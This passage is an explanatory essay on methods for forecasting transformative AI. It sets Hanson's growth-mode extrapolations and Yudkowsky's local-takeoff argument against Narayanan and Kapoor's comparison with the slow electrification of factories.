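# Forecasting transformative AI by analogy with past technologies or by causal models

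## Two ways to forecast something that has not happened before

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This has not happened yet, and forecasters disagree about how to predict it. Some look at earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy, at the Industrial Revolution, or at the decades factories took to switch to electricity, and expect AI to follow a similar course. Others think these similarities are superficial. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. They think a forecaster has to work out what causes what: how AI improves, what limits that improvement, and how the result affects everything else.

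### When, how fast, and for whom

A forecast of transformative AI can be about when it will arrive, how fast things will change afterward, or how widely the gains will spread. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. For example, transformative AI could arrive next year but take fifty years to come into ordinary use.

In *Outside View of Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) forecast the next jump in the growth of the world economy. He thought the jump was perhaps already overdue and would certainly look substantially overdue if it still had not happened in a century. He expected the change to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month, compared with about every 15 years when he wrote. He expected the gains to be only moderately unequal between those who started the change and everyone else.

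Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, also expected fast change, but with the gains concentrated in one project. He predicted a local takeoff, in which AI improves AI within that project, each improvement speeds up the next, and the rest of the world falls behind. AI improving AI in this way, whether local or not, is called an intelligence explosion. Hanson and Yudkowsky also mean different things by speed, since Hanson's figures are for the growth of the whole economy, while Yudkowsky has in mind the abilities of one AI system.

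### One essay, forecast several ways

Yudkowsky illustrates the terms of the dispute with a student who has an essay to write and intends to finish it eight days before the deadline. Suppose the student plans two days of reading, three of drafting and one of revision, starting tomorrow. A forecast like this, built from the details of the case at hand, is an inside view.

A friend ignores the student's plan for the essay and asks about the last three assignments. The student had meant to finish them ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. So the friend predicts that the essay will be ready one day before the deadline. This is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, ignoring the details of the present one. Those past cases are called the reference class. In Yudkowsky's version, the forecaster also has records of more than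 150 assignments by other students, so a good deal of evidence supports the prediction.

But the friend had to choose that class. It could have been the student's own essays, all essays for the same course, or everything the student has ever had to finish by a fixed date, and these may give different answers. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes the choice as a trade-off. The widest class gives the best statistics but may be too mixed to compare with the case at hand. A narrow class makes a more natural comparison, but the new case may lie outside the range of cases it contains.

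Now suppose the student has just started university and has never written an essay. The friend remembers that the student once had to paint a fence before a party, put it off, and finished in the dark the night before. The friend predicts that the essay will go the same way. This is an analogy, a forecast from one or a few cases that resemble the present one in some respect. It may be a good forecast if the same habit of putting things off is behind both. If the fence and the essay share only a deadline, the friend has found a surface similarity, a shared feature that gives no reason to expect others, because the causes may differ.

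A causal model, or mechanistic model, describes the processes that produce an outcome and derives the outcome from them. A model of the essay might assume that the student writes 500 words a day and has 2,000 to write, so the work takes four days. It might also assume that the student starts only when the time left equals the time needed plus one spare day. The student would then start five days before the deadline and finish one day before it. This matches the friend's answer, but the model can also handle changes that have no past record. If a tool doubled the student's writing speed, the model would predict a later start but no earlier finish. The weakness is that every step has to be right. If the student actually writes 400 words a day, the work takes five days and there is no spare day.

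The student's original plan was also an inside view, but a poor one, because it left out the habit of starting late. A causal model also works from the details of the case, so people class it with the inside view, but it need not be as optimistic as the plan.

### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked each member to write down how long the rest of the work would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had done from the same point. Fox answered that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Fox's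 own estimate had been as optimistic as the others', even though he already knew this.

The team finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's range a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He claims more generally that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly correct answer, and can reveal that the inside view is far off.

In their 1977 report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky called the two approaches "internal" and "external". They gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, and blamed it on neglect of the record of similar cases. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) later found that students expected to hand in their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" came into use through *Timid Choices and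 Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), an article on decisions in organisations. It traces overoptimistic forecasts to an inside view that ties predictions to plans and scenarios. The outside view instead uses "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects", a definition Hanson later quoted.

The 1977 procedure did not require anyone to throw the details of the case away. The forecaster begins with the average of the reference class and moves from there towards the expert's own estimate, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates predict:

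forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. The forecast ranges from the class average when ρ is 0 to the expert's own estimate when ρ is 1. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who thinks a book will sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better 80 per cent of the time. This gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

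This formula is hard to apply to transformative AI because there is no long list of earlier cases to average, and no record of past predictions and outcomes from which to compute ρ. Kahneman and Tversky recognized this kind of problem, giving as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They accepted that an expert answering such questions has only the details of the case to go on.

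They did partly solve the related problem of cases that look too different to compare, by changing the quantity being forecast. The costs of two unlike development projects may be unrelated, but the percentages by which they overrun their budgets may be quite comparable. Hanson's doubling times similarly let him compare farming and industry on one scale.

People disagree about which method to use for forecasting an unprecedented event. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes someone who held that, since nobody has ever seen AI take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI himself, thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there were plenty of past takeoffs to count.

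### What people now call an outside view

People have also broadened the term "outside view" to cover more than reference classes. Kokotajlo collected the things he had heard people describe as an outside view, which included using reference classes, trusting expert surveys and feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He complains that the good reputation of reference classes lends credibility to everything else with the same label. In AI forecasting, the most important uses of the term to distinguish are statistics, analogies and trend lines.

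The student's friend had statistics from many similar cases. Yudkowsky accepts forecasts based on such statistics when the new case differs from the past ones no more than they differ from each other, and when much the same forces are at work in all of them. He compares this to drawing one more ball from a barrel after drawing a great many. Some forecasters have tried to build classes of similar cases for AI. Kokotajlo mentions four that Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economic effects of AI, used to forecast the arrival of transformative AI.

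An analogy with one or a few cases is weaker evidence than a reference class, even when the cases are as important as the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities. The line between the two is not sharp, and Hanson's forecast is close to it because it relies on perhaps four past transitions: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay thought that calling Hanson's argument an outside view overstated its strength.

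A forecaster can extrapolate AI's own past trend, such as the performance of successive language models, without comparing AI to another technology. Many people call this the outside view, because it doesn't require explaining why performance improves. But the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put extrapolating trends among the habits of the inside view, in a book review that Hanson (2005) passed on to a mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Kahneman's textbook team had extrapolated in this way when it projected from the two chapters it had already written, which turned out to be easier than the later ones.

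Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation as both an outside view and an inside view. It is an outside view when a forecaster only extends a trend, and an inside view when they also argue that it is the right trend to extend. That argument is hard to avoid, because one forecaster may extend the trend in language model performance while another extends the trend in gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. If the two trends imply different dates, choosing between them requires some idea of what drives AI.

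Kokotajlo advised forecasters to stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and to name the method instead. Another reviewer of his essay kept the terms because, in the reviewer's view, they still mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Hanson sees the difference as one of degree. In a reply under Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that outside views rely on more visible features whose value is widely known, while inside views rely on more internal features and longer chains of inference.

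### Method and conclusion

Analogy with the past can produce cautious or dramatic forecasts, depending on the reference class. In 2005, Hanson suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Three years later he took the outside view again and forecast an economy that doubles in weeks, this time using whole eras of growth as his reference class rather than single innovations.

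The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reason from earlier technologies and expect gradual change. Among those who prefer causal models, Davidson's work on growth points to fast change, while the economist Daron Acemoglu's work points to modest change.

| | Fast change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| **Analogy** | Hanson: a new era of growth, as after farming and industry | Narayanan and Kapoor: slow spread through the economy, as with electricity |
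| **Causal model** | Yudkowsky: an AI that improves itself and leaves the world behind. Davidson: AI that automates research and so speeds up growth | Acemoglu: modest gains, from the limited share of tasks that AI can take over at a profit |

"Fast" growth can mean very different rates here. Davidson calls growth explosive when gross world product rises by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. At the slow end of Hanson's range, the economy would double every month and grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

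## The case for forecasting from past jumps in economic growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the last two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes. Within a mode, the world economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. That interval became far shorter when hunting gave way to farming, and again when industry arrived. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks comes from asking what would happen if the interval shortened once more by a similar factor.

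### Two million years of output

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so economists estimate it from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and when they learned to produce more, the population grew but income per person mostly didn't. The economic historian Brad De Long used this relationship to estimate gross world product over a long period from population estimates. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period.

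Hanson kept most of De Long's series but replaced the oldest part, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This left him with 54 data points for the whole of human history, and critics dispute how much he can infer from them.

### Fitting growth modes to the data

Hanson first tried adding several exponential terms together:

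world product = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term is one growth mode, where D is its doubling time, t is time in years, and A is its size at t = 0. A fast mode can exist for a long time before anyone notices it. Suppose an old economy produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new activity produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. For a century the new activity hardly affects the total. After 150 years it produces 1,024 units against the old economy's 1,122, and from then on it largely determines how fast the total grows.

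With four terms, the formula fits the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. Hanson compared this with a hyperbola, a curve on which growth accelerates continuously and output becomes infinite at a definite date. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the growth modes, because the four-term formula has eight adjustable numbers, compared with only two or three for a hyperbola.

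One of the four terms was a puzzle. It doubled every 58 years, dominated from 1730 to 1903, and matched no obvious era. Hanson thought it was only there because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to describe. He therefore replaced the sum with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination, a formula economists use to describe how easily one thing can take the place of another:

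C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a determines how suddenly growth passes from the old to the new. When a is 1, C is x + y. When a is very large, C is the larger of x and y, so the economy switches to the new growth rate at once. When a is close to 0, the switch is extremely slow.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Began to dominate (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Began to dominate (CES) |
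|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the CES version, which needs only three modes and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 per cent and the same number of adjustable parameters. He found that a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

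In the CES formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and the weight of the new mode is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). With these values, farming had to become 2.5 times as large as hunting to have 90 per cent of the weight, while industry has to become about 14 billion times as large as the mode before it. Even at a doubling every 6.3 years, that takes more than two centuries from the point where the two are equal.

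This also explains how an industrial mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years can fit an economy that doubles every 15 years. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a March 2000 mailing-list message, Hanson explained that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where growth is only half as fast as it will be at the end. The CES fit therefore implies that growth should keep rising towards roughly 12 per cent a year, even without another jump.

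### What makes a growth mode

Many things grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once the size of that economy limits them. According to Hanson, a new growth mode begins in the rare case where a fast-growing process changes the economy enough to keep its pace even after it has become most of the economy. Only a handful of the thousands of large changes in history have done this. The others left the growth rate roughly unchanged, however important they looked.

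Hanson reads the values of the parameter *a* as showing how the old and new modes affected each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting and the change was sharp. Better farming released workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming, so the change to industry was smooth. But Hanson saw a problem with taking the modes' names literally, because if industry only overtakes the older mode in 2020, much of what people think of as the industrial economy must belong to the older mode.

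Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the modern rate before the economy was, and found scientific journals. Their number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He thought this weakly suggested that the real novelty of the industrial era was how networks of specialists create and spread knowledge.

Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start earlier is that a growth mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work at all. Alternatively, people in a larger economy may make more attempts to find a new mode. In both cases the change comes at roughly a given size of economy, so Hanson measures the length of a mode by the number of times output doubled rather than in years.

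### How fast the next mode would be

The extrapolation assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones in size. Using the doubling times from the simple sum, and leaving out the unexplained 58-year term:

- From hunting to farming: 230,000 ÷ 860 ≈ 267 times faster.
- From farming to industry: 860 ÷ 15 ≈ 57 times faster.
- A further jump of 267 times: 15 years ÷ 267 ≈ 20 days, or about three weeks.
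- A further jump of 57 times: 15 years ÷ 57 ≈ 96 days, or about three months.

An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. One that doubles every three weeks grows about 170,000-fold.

Hanson has published several ranges, and the arithmetic accounts for most of the differences between them. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list message, gave the earliest and widest range, a doubling time between one month and four years. The four-year figure matches the jump from the 58-year term to the 15-year term, a speed-up of only about four times. If that term is just a side effect of the formula, as Hanson came to think, the four-year figure should be dropped too. It was the only mild forecast, since an economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, too slowly to count as explosive growth on Davidson's definition.

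The CES fit pushed the forecast towards faster growth by removing the small jump and starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15. Repeating the speed-up from farming (about 246 times) or industry (about 144 times) then gives a next doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson also used the much earlier change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which gives 2.1 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the three figures agree only in the CES version. When he added the modes instead, the same three eras gave three weeks to three months, and the change from brains gave five weeks.

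Hanson expected a doubling time of "weeks, not years" in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the March 2000 message announcing a revision of the paper. By December, the wording in the abstract was "days, not years", preceded by "weakly suggests". He had not necessarily found a faster rate, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days.

In 2008 he settled on a doubling time of a week to a month. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, derives this from speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and an economy that doubles in about 15 years. Those numbers give three weeks to three months. A week to a month is about right if the starting doubling time is 6.3 years, so the article seems to combine the observed growth rate with a forecast from the CES fit.

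The choice of starting point changes the answer by a factor of more than two, but only the four-year version is close to ordinary growth. Recent forecasts are much lower. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect some from people who work on AI or write about it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, think even 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. This conflicts only partly with Hanson's forecast, which allows a century, because they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

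### When it would come, and how long it would take

To estimate when the next growth mode will arrive, Hanson counts how many times the world's output doubled during each past mode. In the CES fit, output doubled 8.9 times during hunting and 7.6 times during farming. It had already doubled more than 9.2 times during industry by 2000. If industry had lasted only as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, which fits Hanson's remark in 2008 that the jump was perhaps overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode arrives in 2072. Hanson also tried counting only the doublings that occurred while each mode dominated, which moved the three dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

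To test the method, Hanson fitted the same formulas using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020. However, its estimate of the industrial mode's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating speed than dates. The test was fairly easy because the industrial transition was well under way by 1900.

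It would be harder to forecast industry from within the farming era. A forecaster in 1600 with Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming would have known that the economy was doubling every 860 years and that growth had sped up by factors of about 148 and 267 in the earlier jumps. Assuming another jump of similar size, the forecaster would have predicted an industrial economy that doubled every three to six years. The observed doubling time is 15 years, so this prediction is too fast, but it is far closer than a forecast that the old growth rate would continue. Hanson similarly says that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed as fantastic at the time as his does now.

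Hanson expects the transition itself to be quick because each earlier one took less time than the old economy needed to double. The transition to farming took a few thousand years, while the hunting economy before it doubled about every 250,000 years. The transition to industry took a few centuries, while the farming economy doubled every 900 years. For an economy that doubles every 15 years, this pattern suggests a transition of a few years at most. In the 2008 article, Hanson estimates that if the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and would grow perhaps a million-fold in the two years after that.

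In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago, without the sudden leap in human behaviour that many archaeologists had placed at 50,000 years ago. He cited new finds in support, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden leap, but they give less support to the CES fit. In that fit the change to farming was sharp and the change to industry smooth, whereas Hanson now described the two as about equally smooth.

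### Why the next jump might come from AI

Past growth rates do not show which invention would start a new growth mode, so Hanson turns to economics. He argues in IEEE Spectrum that improving one small part of the economy cannot speed up the whole very much. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a few per cent of a rich economy. Even an extraordinary advance in nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of manufacturing equipment, which he put at less than 10 per cent of US output. Because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, a machine that could do most of what workers do would affect nearly every part of the economy.

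Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without any such jump. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as a landscape, where the tasks people do best are on the highest ground and a rising sea covers those that machines do better. So far the water has risen slowly up a slope. When machines took over a task, the tasks left to people usually became more valuable. For example, mass production made it worth paying more for car designers. But if many human jobs lie on a wide plateau at about the same height, a small further rise would flood them all at once.

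He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up:

- A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
- Computing has long become cheaper much faster than the economy has grown. Once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that speed too.
- A faster-growing economy spends more on computers and uses them more, so they improve faster than before.

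For this argument, it is enough that machines can do most mental work as well as humans and that someone can make more of them cheaply. They don't have to be cleverer than people or able to redesign themselves. When he wrote the article, Hanson thought the most likely way to get such machines within a century was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer. The three reasons don't depend on that route, so they would apply equally to AI built in another way.

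The mechanism supports a jump, but not clearly one as large as Hanson extrapolates from history. He has built causal models himself, and they are less dramatic than his extrapolation. In one, which a reader quotes in a comment under *Testing My Growth Model*, the economy grows 4.3 per cent a year without machine intelligence and 45 per cent with it, so that output doubles every 18 months. That is a tenfold speed-up, well short of the 60 to 250 times he takes from past jumps, although he says in the growth-mode paper that such models also allow for much faster growth. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) tries to explain growth through the supply of and demand for investment capital, and has the economy moving to a fast mode in roughly another century and a half.

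### Why the gains would spread

Hanson thinks history is evidence against a local takeoff like the one Yudkowsky predicts. Whoever starts a new growth mode gains an advantage, but that advantage seems to have shrunk with each transition. *Outside View of Singularity* gives three possible reasons.

First, suppose the pioneers of a new growth mode keep their lead for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. As doubling times have shortened, fewer generations fit into that lead, so the pioneers' descendants have less opportunity to outgrow everyone else.

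Hanson's second reason is that people have become better at sharing information. An animal with a useful mutation cannot pass it to unrelated animals, so the mutation spreads only as its descendants replace the others. A farmer's neighbours, however, can copy the farmer, so they can survive the advance instead of being replaced.

Third, economies have become more dependent on each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe, which it traded with and learned from. Western Europe as a whole gained a much larger advantage over outsiders. As larger regions come to depend on each other, it becomes harder for a small group to displace the rest.

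Hanson considers the last two trends fairly robust but admits that the first is sensitive to the length of a generation. This is a serious weakness in applying the first trend to AI, because if engineers can copy a machine worker in minutes, a great many generations fit into even a short lead.

Hanson gives a more recent example, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a collection of their 2008 blog posts. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought few groups had ever had such a head start with such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that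 tools need a few great ideas but also thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did far less to improve the process of improvement itself than AI would.

Hanson forecasts fairly even gains among rival projects and regions, but not among individuals. In IEEE Spectrum, he expects the owners of land and machine businesses to become rich about as fast as the economy grows, while wages could fall too low for most people to live on. He also expects winner-take-all effects among the machines, with perhaps trillions of copies of a few especially productive minds.

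### The argument about method

Hanson argues for using history partly because of how detailed forecasts go wrong. Predicting how AI will develop means getting a long series of steps right. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, the whole scenario is only about 35 per cent likely. Each step sounds plausible, so the forecaster may not notice how uncertain the result has become. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson says people keep making such forecasts even after a warning, partly because details are a good way to show off what they know. They then explain why their own case is an exception, as investors did with internet companies in the 1990s. He expected to hear the same about AI and proposed to listen with "a wary open mind".

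This argument favours simple forecasts over elaborate ones, but it does not show that growth rates are the right simple thing to look at. Yudkowsky called comparisons with farming and industry surface analogies, and Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", a post in their book. An abstraction, in his sense, ignores some details in order to bring out others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, a person needs its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils, but not its colour or texture. Colour and texture do matter for deciding whether it would look good on a wall, and for that purpose it may be useful to compare the hammer to a mask. So for Hanson no feature is superficial in itself, and a forecaster has to ask whether it is useful for the question at hand.

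People learn about new things by comparing them with old ones, even though every new thing differs in its details from everything before it, as AI will. Hanson thinks the relevant abstractions for AI come from research on innovation and economic growth. Yudkowsky described a system whose abilities suddenly grow faster because its knowledge feeds back into its own growth. Economists had studied systems of that general kind for decades, and thousands of them had tested the concepts they used.

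New abstractions have no such record. In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson says it is "way too easy" to invent them, and he advises trying them first on familiar things, where mistakes show up quickly. If an astronomer proposed a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of the distant universe, other scientists would want to find or make some of it nearby before believing the explanation. Likewise, a theory of how Einstein had his great insights should also explain the insights of ordinary people, because there are far more of those to check it against. A theory of how minds improve themselves should first explain some improvement that has already happened. In a later blog post, "Vet Abstractions", Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on untested abstractions.

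Hanson's own forecast only partly passes this test. Economists often use exponential growth, and they have studied the Industrial Revolution as a change from slow growth to fast. But when Hanson wrote his paper, he knew of nobody who had formally modelled all of history as a sequence of growth modes. The idea that each jump should resemble the last was therefore also new, and he was applying it to the distant future. He did try it on the twentieth century and on prehistory, but he had only two or three earlier jumps from which to estimate the size of the next one.

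## The case for forecasting from electricity, steam and other past technologies

While Hanson compares AI with whole eras of growth, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with single technologies, above all electricity, and forecast much slower change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will determine how fast AI spreads and what it changes, and they expect this to take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

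Steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy came to use them and they prompted further inventions. Economic historians have estimated how long each took to raise output. Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of evidence and also explain why the delays occurred and why AI should face them too.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into ordinary use, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building a new language model is invention, making a legal research tool from it is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

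Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something limits the speed of each stage of AI's development and adoption. For invention, they doubt that new ideas increase in proportion to research. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they cite a study of over a billion citations in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and may now be neglecting alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect AI's benefits and harms to come mainly from people using it.

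Innovation is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took a few hours to learn chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests, and the data from those tests improved the driving. That took more than two decades because companies could only safely expand testing a little in each round. Developers also need knowledge that nobody in an organisation has written down, so they may have to repeat the learning in every industry, or even every firm. For AI to discover which drugs or economic policies work, someone has to try them on people, which societies rightly restrict.

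Diffusion is slowest where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. The health software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

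Innovation and diffusion also depend on each other. Developers learn from users what to fix, and the improved product attracts more users. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this process took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

They don't expect AI to take over a large part of the economy all at once, either. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to other tasks, some of them new. A single job can also include tasks that AI will become able to do at very different times. A lorry driver also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and handles paperwork, and AI may manage motorway driving long before it can do all of these. This conflicts with Hanson's picture, in which machines become able to do many jobs at about the same time.

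Narayanan and Kapoor limit the comparison to what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and leave out military AI. They also decline to forecast beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people remain in control. Their reason is that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about industry but could not have foreseen computers. Hanson's forecast covers a century, so he could be right about the later part even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the next few decades.

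### How factories switched to electricity

The argument from electrification relies on the economic historian Paul David, whose *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) tried to explain why computers seemed to be everywhere but had not raised productivity. David compared his own time with 1900, which was about as far from Edison's breakthroughs as 1990 was from Intel's first microprocessor. Edison had introduced his lamp in 1879 and opened central generating stations in London and New York soon after. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, uses the figure for homes in discussing AI.

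The energy analyst Warren Devine collected the figures for later decades in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last column below is calculated from his index of output per hour of work.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Yearly growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 2.4% |
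| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% |

Productivity grew most slowly in the decade when electricity's share of factory power rose from a quarter to more than half. In the following decade it grew about five times as fast. Output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, also began to rise.

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) attributes the delay to the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory usually had one central engine, which turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected these shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

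Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. At first, most replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor might drive more than a thousand looms. For a small factory this was often cheaper than steam, but the work changed little.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This let them switch off idle groups and put workshops in separate wings. It typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

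Manufacturers gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could arrange the machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and install overhead cranes where shafts had been in the way. Many reported 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

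Engineers recognised this long before most factories changed. By 1904, most observers expected individual motors to replace other methods for nearly all large tools. But a factory with separate motors needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, since each motor had to meet the highest demand of its own machine. Many owners also had working steam-era factories that were not worth replacing. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shaft until 1962. So for much of the delay, the cost of rebuilding was a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas.

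Electricity was probably not the only cause of the jump in the 1920s. Devine also points to the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, which the historian Alfred Chandler described. Henry Ford, for example, took control of mines, shipping and rail freight as well as factories, and within five years cut the time from ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors alone would not have achieved all of this, because some of the improvement came from better management of the whole supply chain. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisation matters. It also weakens the case for expecting AI to raise productivity after a similar delay, because the timing in the 1920s partly reflects other changes that happened to coincide.

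David himself warned that the comparison between computers and electricity has many limits if taken literally. Others thought the two had little in common, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* later defended the comparison against them with further evidence.

### Steam took longer

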